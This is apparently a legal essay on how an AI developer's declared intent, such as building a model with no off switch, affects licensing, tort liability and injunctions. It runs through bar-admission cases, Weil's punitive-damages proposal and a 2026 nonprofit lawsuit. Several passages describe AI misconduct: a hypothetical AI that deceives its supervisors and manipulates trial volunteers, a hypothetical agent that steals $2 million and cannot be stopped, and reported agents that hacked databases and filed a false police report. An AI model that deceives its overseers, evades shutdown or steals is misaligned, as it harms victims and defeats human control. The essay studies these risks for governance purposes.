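On the same day, in *Law Students Research Council v. Wadmond*, Stewart changed sides and wrote for a majority that upheld New York's questions. New York asked whether applicants had joined a group that they *knew* was advocating the overthrow of the government by force or other unlawful means and, if so, whether they had had "the specific intent" to further that aim. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted these questions because it had already allowed criminal punishment of people who had both that knowledge and that intent.

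New York also required proof that an applicant "believes in the form of the government of the United States". Stewart thought this wording could raise serious constitutional problems, but he accepted the state's assurance that it meant only a willingness to take the lawyer's oath in good faith.

The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia of First Amendment law summarises *Wadmond* as allowing states to exclude people who want to destroy the government by force. That reading is reasonable, but the students could not identify anyone New York had wrongly refused, so the Court ruled only on the questions.

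A regulator might argue that AI justifies a stricter rule because it is far more dangerous than a bad lawyer. She would have to address *United States v. Robel* (1967), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law barring members of Communist-action groups from jobs in defence plants. The government had invoked national security, but the law applied to members regardless of how active they were or what they intended.

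### Matthew Hale's licence

Matthew Hale led the World Church of the Creator, a white supremacist group. He said that he hated Jews and Black people and would deport them if he came to power, but he publicly disavowed violence, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Pontifex Esq*. Although he had a law degree and had passed the Illinois bar exam, a panel of the state's Committee on Character and Fitness refused to certify him in December 1998, and a second panel confirmed the refusal in June 1999.

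The first panel wrote that certain truths about equality "must be preferred over the values found in the First Amendment". The second thought Hale was "on a collision course" with the profession's rules. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to review the case, but Justice Heiple dissented. In *In re Matter of Matthew F. Hale* (1999), he objected that the committee seemed to be refusing Hale for misconduct it merely predicted, and asked whether the state could disbar a practising lawyer for saying the same things. The U.S. Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Hale's appeal, the Southeast Missourian reported in *Court raises concerns about all of our freedoms*. That decision left the refusal in place but did not endorse it.

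This refusal is hard to reconcile with *Baird*. The panels relied on Hale's opinions and a guess about how he would behave, and didn't find that he intended to break a particular rule.

Later events seemed to support the panels' decisions. Days after the second decision, one of Hale's followers shot eleven people, killing two. Hale described the shootings as a response to the decision, which bar officials took as further proof of his bad character, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hate and the Law*. In January 2003 federal agents arrested him over a plot to kill a judge who had presided over a trademark case about his church's name. A jury convicted him in 2004, and he received 40 years in prison. In an opinion reproduced on the legal blog Scrivener's Error (2003), an appeals court found it "difficult to imagine" that the committee would now vote for him.

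But the panels had predicted that he would violate rules against discrimination, not that he would plot a murder. One case also can't show how often such predictions are right, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have behaved as lawyers. An AI regulator would have the same problem, since it would never see how the companies it refused would have behaved with a licence.

### The founder recants

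The founder's announcement is easier to use against him than Hale's speeches were, because it describes the model he wants a licence to build. Likewise, an applicant for a reactor licence who promised to remove the control rods couldn't expect the Commission to treat that promise as a political opinion.

However, the cases on specific intent concern unlawful aims, and American law doesn't yet require AI systems to have an off switch. Congress could make a working off switch a condition of every licence. An applicant who says he intends to build uncontrollable AI would then be declaring an intent to break that condition, and the regulator could refuse him whatever his motive.

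Suppose the applicant comes back six months later and says he has changed his mind and the model will have an off switch. The regulator can ask whether he means it, but under *Baird* she shouldn't require him to stop believing that AI deserves its freedom. Plenty of people obey laws they think are wrong, so the question is whether he will comply in good faith, as with the New York lawyers' oath.

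The applicant's word is weak evidence, because he has raised several hundred million dollars that he can't use without a licence. He does have some reason to be honest, since a false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. Better evidence would be that his engineers have restored the shutdown code and that he has told his investors about the change.

The regulator could also license the founder on two conditions: that outside engineers test the shutdown mechanism before each stage of training, and that someone other than the founder has the authority to use it. The second condition is probably more important, because even a perfect shutdown mechanism is useless if the only person who can use it thinks doing so is murder. If both conditions work, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the founder was sincere.

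### The founder says nothing

A more careful founder would never have made the announcement. If he has said nothing in public, the regulator has to ask.

An applicant can be denied a licence solely for refusing to answer a proper question. George Anastaplo, an instructor at the University of Chicago, wouldn't tell the Illinois bar whether he was a Communist. He wasn't one and refused on principle, according to the Free Speech Center's *In re Anastaplo*, but the Supreme Court upheld his exclusion in 1961. The Court has never expressly overruled that decision, and in *Wadmond* it repeated that examiners may exclude an applicant for refusing to answer. But *Baird* protects an applicant who refuses to answer a question about beliefs.

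Applied to an AI licence, these cases suggest the following answers, though a court might treat a company differently from a young lawyer.

| Question on the form | Could he refuse to answer and still get the licence? |
|---|---|
| Do you think AI should replace humanity? | Yes |
| Have you ever belonged to a successionist group? | Probably |
| Do you intend to run this model without a way to shut it down? | Probably not |
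| How will you shut it down at each stage of training? | No |

The applicant might lie when answering the third question. He would find it harder to lie when answering the fourth, because he has to describe a mechanism that an engineer can test.

If the regulator refuses a licence, she should tell the applicant why and let him reply. The Supreme Court required this for bar applicants in *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), and Mark and Scher think an AI licensing law may raise similar questions of fair procedure.

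An applicant might also keep quiet until he has the licence and then announce his real plan on a podcast. This raises the same question Heiple asked about practising lawyers. The regulator could inspect the company immediately and revoke the licence if the engineers had disabled the off switch. If the switch still worked, the announcement alone would not have broken any licence condition.

### Refusals that need no new law

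Governments and companies can refuse to deal with the founder even without a licensing law. An agency that funds AI research can require recipients to keep their models under human control, much as the 2026 biology policy attaches conditions to grants. It has less freedom to judge a recipient's opinions. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive funding. By the same logic, an agency could probably forbid the founder from spending its grant on an unstoppable model but could not make him sign a statement against successionism.

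Public contracts can have more influence because they are worth more. Federal buyers already have to check a contractor's record of integrity. OpenAI's ideas for a federal law, set out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), include a "procurement gate", presumably a rule that the government buys only from developers who meet safety requirements. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the gate relies on other things that would have to exist first. The gate also would not stop a founder who has no interest in selling to the government, and officials could misuse it to punish a company for its views.

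A cloud provider has more freedom, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private businesses. It can generally turn the founder away because it dislikes his manifesto, or close his account if he breaks its terms. Only a small number of companies can rent him the thousands of chips he needs, so a few refusals might delay him for months. Refusals would matter much less to the lone developer, who needs only a few servers and can rent them under another name.

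Insurers have a financial reason to read what the founder says. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the customer expected or intended, and an insurer can often cancel a policy if the customer lied about something important on the application. The founder may therefore be unable to get insurance, or his policy may not pay out after an accident. American law doesn't require AI developers to carry insurance, so he can go without it unless his investors or landlord insist.

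These private refusals are quick, but they come with few safeguards. A cloud company doesn't have to give reasons or hold a hearing.

### Judging the person or the plan

The main argument for a character test is that it takes little work and can be applied early. A regulator can read a founder's announcement in five minutes, before he has bought any chips. Testing an advanced model takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and most of the evidence doesn't exist until training is under way. A safety plan also depends on the people who carry it out. An owner who never wanted a shutdown mechanism can have it removed soon after an inspector approves it, and if he then publishes the model's weights, revoking his licence achieves very little.

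But a character test, like any rule based on declared intent, catches people who are honest about unusual views and misses those who keep quiet. A regulator would also have to guess, as the Illinois panels did, and each administration could decide which opinions were disqualifying.

A safety plan is harder to fake than a stated aim because other people can check it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that a government can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The test also disregards the applicant's opinions, so a successionist with a reliable off switch would pass, while a humanist without one would fail.

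It seems best for the regulator to judge the plan and use the applicant's statements to decide how closely to scrutinise it. If an applicant has said he doesn't want an off switch, the regulator can inspect more often and insist that someone else control the switch. A statement should be grounds for refusal only if it describes a present intention to break a condition of the licence.

In *Wadmond*, Stewart allowed that it might be wise to drop character screening and rely on penalties after admission, such as disbarment. Relying on later penalties is reasonable for lawyers, since a dishonest one usually harms a limited number of clients before somebody stops him, but it is much less reasonable for a model that nobody could stop. The regulator would therefore need to check the developer's plan before training starts.

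Judging the plan would also be fairer to the executive who publicly warns about the risk. Under a character test, a hostile regulator could quote her interviews as proof that she runs a dangerous company. If the regulator judged her plan, the same interviews would help show that she understood the risk, but she would still have to prove that her precautions worked.

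## Paying for harm: how stated intent changes civil liability

A licensing official would judge a developer before he starts work, but a court that awards damages usually sees him only after his AI has hurt somebody. The victim only has to show that her version of events is more likely than not, and for most claims she doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted to hurt anyone. A public declaration of intent makes it easier for her to win the case but sometimes makes it harder to collect damages.

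### Carelessness

In California, people are liable for the results of their wilful acts and for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, according to the Legislature's summary of the rule when it considered an AI bill in 2025. Failing to take ordinary care is negligence. To prove it, the victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable injury.

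Careful AI companies are hard to sue for negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example in *Your AI Breaks It?* of a man who hits somebody with his SUV. A court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer skipped a well-established precaution but not whether it was reasonable to build a powerful and poorly understood system at all. A company that did the usual testing would probably not be liable if somebody got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

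The laboratory founder is easier to hold liable because he left out a precaution, the off switch, and said so. His announcement shows he foresaw that nobody would be able to stop the model, and that he omitted the switch on principle, not because it was too difficult. He could still avoid liability by disputing causation. If the model empties a bank account in four seconds, nobody would have reached a switch in time, so its absence didn't cause the loss.

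The executive who warned of the danger in interviews also showed that she foresaw it. But whether she was negligent depends on what she did about it, and her spending on safety is evidence that she took care.

In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail". It matters most to the lone developer who advertises that his AI acts on its own, because that would also be his most natural excuse. He can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else, such as a victim who left her accounts unprotected. But if he published a manifesto about what the agent would do, he will have trouble claiming that he couldn't have foreseen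 it.

### Dangerous activities, defective products and intended harm

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if he was careful. This is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people do them carefully. Weil thinks courts should treat creating powerful, poorly understood AI as one of these activities, but he describes negligence as the only clearly available route to liability now.

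A declaration adds little to a strict liability claim, because the rule depends on the activity and not on the defendant's state of mind. It could even help the founder, who could argue that an off switch would have removed most of the danger, so his work was not the kind of activity that stays dangerous despite reasonable care. But that argument comes close to admitting negligence, which would help a victim who sued on that ground. The usual American rule on strict liability also covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't help someone whose money an AI agent had stolen.

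In product liability, a design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger. The victim normally needs an expert to show that the alternative was practical. If the founder has said that his engineers could have included an off switch and that he told them not to, his statement provides much of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from the expert.

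Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot to go ahead. The lone developer may escape product liability anyway, because it applies to commercial sellers and he gave his agent away. A revised EU directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it similarly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

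The last kind of claim is for an intentional wrong, such as hitting someone or taking their property. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) quotes a standard definition under which a person can intend a consequence that he knows is "certain, or substantially certain" to follow. As under the English test in *Woollin*, a developer who only wants an agent that nobody can stop doesn't necessarily intend it to steal, but he probably does if he writes that it will take whatever money it needs.

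### Punitive damages and insurance

A victim who proves more than carelessness can ask for punitive damages, which a court adds to her compensation to punish the defendant. In California she needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who knowingly disregards other people's safety, even without a wish to injure her.

The Ford Pinto cases show how much easier it can be to win punitive damages than a criminal conviction. A California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was badly burned in a Pinto, but the judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. An Indiana jury later acquitted the company of reckless homicide over deaths in another Pinto. The Supreme Court has since said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional.

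Liability policies commonly exclude intended harm, so strong evidence of intent can prevent a victim from collecting insurance money. California goes further and bars insurers from covering losses from a policyholder's wilful acts or paying punitive damages on the policyholder's behalf. Lawyers often sue for negligence even when they suspect something worse, because a negligent defendant's insurer may pay. That tactic is less likely to work against a developer who has published a manifesto, because the insurer can cite it to deny coverage.

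Intent has the opposite effect in bankruptcy. An individual can usually use bankruptcy to get rid of a court judgment, unless it is for a "willful and malicious injury". In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the debtor must have intended the injury itself, not just the act that led to it. A developer who wanted an unstoppable agent but didn't want it to hurt anyone could probably wipe out the debt, while one who promised that the agent would steal probably could not. A debt that survives bankruptcy helps the victim only if the developer later has money to pay it.

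### Making developers pay for near misses

If an AI company could pay at most $20 billion, including its insurance, it has no financial reason to care whether its model would cause $20 billion or $20 trillion in damage. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

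Weil proposes charging companies for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part without telling its supervisors. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took by releasing a system willing to deceive people, because a more capable one might have waited for a chance to escape human control altogether.

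The punitive damages needed for each near miss depend on how often near misses happen relative to catastrophes. US regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge $13 billion for each one, which a company with $20 billion could pay. If there were only 10, courts would have to charge $1.3 trillion for each, which the company couldn't pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that in the second case punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks. He would then consider requiring approval before release.

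He combines these damages with compulsory insurance and strict liability, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under the proposal in a 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), the required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Declared intent would matter less under this scheme than it does now, because a careful company would have to pay for harm just as a malicious one would. The warning executive's precautions would no longer help her in court, though they would still save her money by preventing accidents. The founder would be an especially good candidate for punitive damages. Weil would award them only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. An off switch, for example, could prevent the small harm and reduce that risk.

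That condition partly responds to a serious objection. Companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, and the public would then lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil accepts that this could happen. He wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk, but a court would have to estimate that connection, and he admits that nobody yet has good methods for measuring the risks.

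The Constitution may be another obstacle. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. Weil wants to make a developer pay for endangering practically everyone. But the Court has allowed juries to consider harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused. In 1993 it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did.

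AI governance researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think damages should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He also thinks companies know their systems better than regulators do, so it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and charge them when those fail. This argument is reasonable for companies that want to avoid accidents and have money to lose, but much weaker for a developer who wants to get rid of human control.

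Weil acknowledges other limits. Developers could move abroad, and governments that build AI usually have immunity. Some contributions to a disaster are also too indirect for a lawsuit. By publishing Llama 3.1, for example, Meta may have helped competitors catch up and pushed the leading companies to hurry, but a victim of another company's rushed model couldn't sue Meta.

### When somebody else misuses the tool

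If a stranger downloaded the lone developer's agent and ordered it to rob a bank, the victim would have to show that the developer was responsible for another person's crime. Federal courts have made this kind of claim much harder to win since 2005.

In 2005 the Supreme Court decided *MGM v. Grokster*. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software for sharing files directly between computers. Film and music companies sued because people mostly used it to copy songs and films illegally. The Court held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device has lawful uses. The distributor must have shown this aim through clear statements or other active steps.

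The companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that was in legal trouble. They earned more from advertising as people copied more, and they hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted files. According to the opinion on FindLaw, StreamCast's chief technology officer had said, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." The Court overturned a ruling in the companies' favour and sent the case back, but didn't order them to pay. Grokster then settled and closed, and a lower court found StreamCast liable in 2006.

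*Grokster* is the best precedent for using a developer's public statements against him, but the statements have to promote the wrong that somebody committed. Telling users "Use this to empty your neighbour's bank account" would count, but saying "Nobody can switch this off" probably wouldn't, because it promotes a feature rather than a theft. The missing off switch would resemble Grokster's missing filter, which the Court treated as supporting evidence that wasn't enough by itself.

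The next case arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that lets victims recover damages from anyone who knowingly and substantially assists an act of international terrorism. The family said the companies had known ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) gives the test as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody had linked their services to the planning of the attack.

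Mexico also lost when it sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gunmakers from most suits over criminals' use of their products, with an exception if the maker knowingly broke a gun law. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided illegal sales by dealers. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, so the statute barred the suit. A helper must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The makers knew that some dealers broke the law, but they sold to everyone on the same terms. Even a Colt pistol decorated with the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata didn't show that they wanted cartels to buy it, because many law-abiding people might also like it.

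The justices contrasted this with the case of a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed, offered him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even though federal officials had warned it that such doctors were using it as a supplier.

In March 2026 *Cox v. Sony* narrowed copyright liability further. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about illegal copying by its customers. Over about two years, Cox cut off 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way,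 and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other theories open, including aiding and abetting.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' copying. None of these decisions binds a state court hearing an ordinary negligence claim, because *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism law, the Mexican case depended on a gun law, and *Cox* is about copyright. But state judges may well find the reasoning persuasive. All three decisions therefore offer some reassurance to a cloud provider that reads a customer's alarming manifesto and rents him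 chips on its normal terms, and to the advocate, whose essays don't help anyone commit a particular wrong.

Giving up control can even protect a developer. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard legal definition of an agent as someone who acts "subject to the principal's control", and the lone developer can truthfully say that his software doesn't fit it. Copyright law has a similar rule, vicarious liability, for people who profit from an infringement they could have stopped. *Cox* did not change that rule, but an appeals court had earlier refused to apply it to Grokster and StreamCast because they could not supervise their users.

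But these cases matter much less if the AI steals without instructions from anyone. Software isn't a legal person, so there is no other wrongdoer for the developer to have helped. The victim can sue the developer directly for what he built and released.

### An agent steals $2 million

In a hypothetical case, the lone developer's agent runs short of money and breaks into the accounts of a Sacramento payroll company. Over nine days it transfers $2 million to itself. The company notices on the second day, after losing $200,000, and asks the developer to stop the agent, but he can't.

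If he released the agent without saying anything, the company first has to find out whose it was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how hard this can be when agents copy themselves, work together and vanish. If the company does find him, it can argue that a careful developer would have kept an off switch, but the switch would have prevented only the last $1.8 million of the loss. Some states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which gives him another argument.

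If he had published a manifesto under his own name, saying that nobody could stop the agent and that it would take whatever money it needed, the company would know whom to sue. There would then be little doubt that the theft was foreseeable, and the company could claim that he intended it. It could therefore ask for the full $2 million, plus perhaps three times that amount in punitive damages.

He has $60,000 in savings, and his $1 million freelance insurance policy covers this kind of negligence. The figures below are invented, and each average is the amount multiplied by the company's chance of winning.

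| | No manifesto | Manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company wins | 40% | 80% |
| Compensation | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $6 million |
| Average value of the claim on paper | $720,000 | $6.4 million |
| Available from his savings | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Available from his insurer | $1 million | None |
| Average amount the company collects | $424,000 | $48,000 |

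Before legal costs, the manifesto makes the claim worth nearly nine times as much on paper but cuts the amount the company can expect to collect to about a ninth. The company would do best if the developer had written only that nobody could stop the agent. That statement would still help to prove negligence, but his insurer would find it harder to argue that he expected a theft. With an 80% chance of winning and the insurance still in place, the company would collect $848,000 on average.

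Most people who release software for free have no such policy. Without one, the company would collect an average of $24,000 if he had said nothing and $48,000 if he had published the manifesto. A lawsuit would probably cost more than either amount, so a sensible company wouldn't sue.

The victim's best hope would be to recover the stolen money itself. If the developer had kept a key to the agent's wallet, a judge could order him to use it. But he gave up his access and would say that he can no longer control the program. The makers of Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency came from, said the same about theirs.

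Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It would hold the agents' money, so victims could sue it and have something to collect. Arbel and colleagues don't think enough people would set up such companies voluntarily, and a developer who wants an agent that nobody owns would be among the least likely to do so.

The laboratory founder is a more promising defendant. With $300 million, his company could pay the whole $8 million judgment and would have a good reason to avoid another one. But if his model did $5 billion of damage, the victims would recover at most 6 cents for every dollar they lost. His investors would lose their investments but would not normally owe anything more.

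### Developers who expect no courts

The threat of damages deters a developer only if he believes that somebody could collect them. His expected cost is the chance that his AI causes harm, times the chance that a court could still make him pay afterwards, times the amount he would owe. If he puts these at 10%, 90% and $100 million, the expected cost is $9 million, and it makes sense for him to spend up to that much on a precaution that would remove the risk.

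A successionist who expects AI to take over from human governments would see no chance of having to pay damages for the outcome that matters most. His expected liability for it is then zero, even if a legislature raised the damages to $100 trillion. As Weil says, nobody can sue over human extinction. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to make developers pay while courts still exist, but they deter only developers who expect a near miss. A founder who sincerely believes that his model will be kind puts the chance of any harm close to zero, and someone who expects the first serious accident to be the last has no reason to worry about smaller ones.

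Lawsuits over small accidents could still use up such a developer's money, and the people around him may be easier to influence than he is. His landlord, cloud provider and most of his engineers probably expect ordinary law to still apply to them in ten years, so they might stop working with him if it looked expensive. But if he already has the chips and a few loyal colleagues, somebody would have to stop him before he causes harm, for instance by asking a judge to forbid the work as a public nuisance (an activity that endangers the community).

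## Court orders to stop development

A claimant can ask for an injunction before a developer's AI has hurt anyone. The judge then has to predict whether it will, and if she wrongly predicts harm, she stops the developer from doing something harmless. She can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks to prevent damage before the trial, and a permanent one if the claimant wins.

### What the claimant has to show

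The leading federal case on preliminary injunctions is *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which an environmental group sought to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Court considered too lenient. The Court ruled for the Navy, which had trained in the area for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal.

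Irreparable harm is harm that money can't put right. Nobody could compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe, so that part of the test is easy to meet, but a claimant would struggle to show that a catastrophe is likely. California's state courts are more flexible because they weigh the claimant's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other.

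To win at trial, the claimant must prove a legal wrong. A judge can't forbid work merely because it is frightening, and no statute in force forbids building uncontrollable AI. Claimants have therefore turned to public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets. California's definition covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property and affects a considerable number of people, even if the defendant doesn't want the harm.

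Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law applies to products. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products.

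A judge can also stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet, which lawyers call an anticipatory nuisance. The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, sued a company that was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. The company had a state permit and nobody had been hurt, but experts testified that the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because serious injury was highly probable. In an opinion no other justice joined, Justice Ryan agreed with the result but suggested a sliding scale, in which judges would require a lower probability for more severe harms. His approach suits AI better than *Winter* does.

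English judges are at least as cautious. In an 1893 case about a planned smallpox hospital in Manchester, the judge required a strong case that the feared harm would happen, and refused the order. Lord Dunedin wrote in 1919 that nobody can get such an order "by merely saying 'Timeo'", Latin for "I am afraid".

A private claimant also needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. Federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge by doctors and medical groups to an abortion drug, holding that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by devoting money to opposing something it dislikes. That rule would probably defeat most campaign groups that sued an AI company in federal court.

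### Four nonprofits against five companies

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more powerful AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, it covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, whether or not a competitor suffers. It lets a court stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

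- letting AI design its own more capable successors, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work
- releasing powerful AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its makers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) summarises their claim that the conduct endangers public health and interferes with the use of property such as computer systems.

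The hacking claim looks the strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and AI agents have done it. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners lists incidents in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. One submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, and nobody has shown that the companies intended any of this, so the nonprofits may have to rely on nuisance for this claim too. No statute forbids building superintelligence or letting AI improve itself, so the claims against those practices depend almost entirely on nuisance or on persuading a judge that they are unfair.

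Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own words. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also quotes Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", Dario Amodei's 25% figure, Mark Zuckerberg on the need to keep superintelligence under human control, and a Google DeepMind paper that raises the possibility of harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

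The most useful admission may be the newest, which Anthropic made in a document for prospective investors two days before the nonprofits sued. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to underwrite. A company can be liable for false statements in such a document, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss the warning as hype. But lawyers who draft these documents list every danger they can think of so that investors can't sue later.

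Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, describes the order the nonprofits want. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar account.

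Such an order would be hard to apply. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at law, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". A company that made its model follow instructions more reliably might break the order, even though the change made the model safer. The order would also bind only these five companies, so their competitors in the United States and China could carry on.

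Standing is much easier to establish in a California court. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the time wasn't spent on the lawsuit. The nonprofits say they have diverted resources from other planned work. If the companies got the case moved to federal court, that court might well find no standing under its stricter rules, but it would then have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

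The companies have better arguments that a court shouldn't decide the question at all. California's courts cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something the legislature has clearly permitted. SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophic risks and manage them under frameworks they write themselves, and the companies could argue that this is how the legislature chose to handle those risks. The nonprofits could reply that a law requiring reports about a danger doesn't authorise anyone to create it. That seems right, but a judge may still hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general statute when lawmakers have spent three years debating specific ones.

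Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of control problems is substantial but the case for this particular order is much weaker. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, and points out that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either. The comparison also helps the nonprofits, because companies need a regulator's approval to sell aircraft or medicines, while AI developers don't need any such approval.

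As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment and the other defendants did not immediately reply, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### Florida asks a judge to hold OpenAI to its word

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already brought a narrower case in June 2026, when he sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he accused the company of negligence, of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and of creating a public nuisance by releasing it without proper safeguards.

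By July, the case was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Uthmeier was trying to return it to state court in Highlands County (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction.

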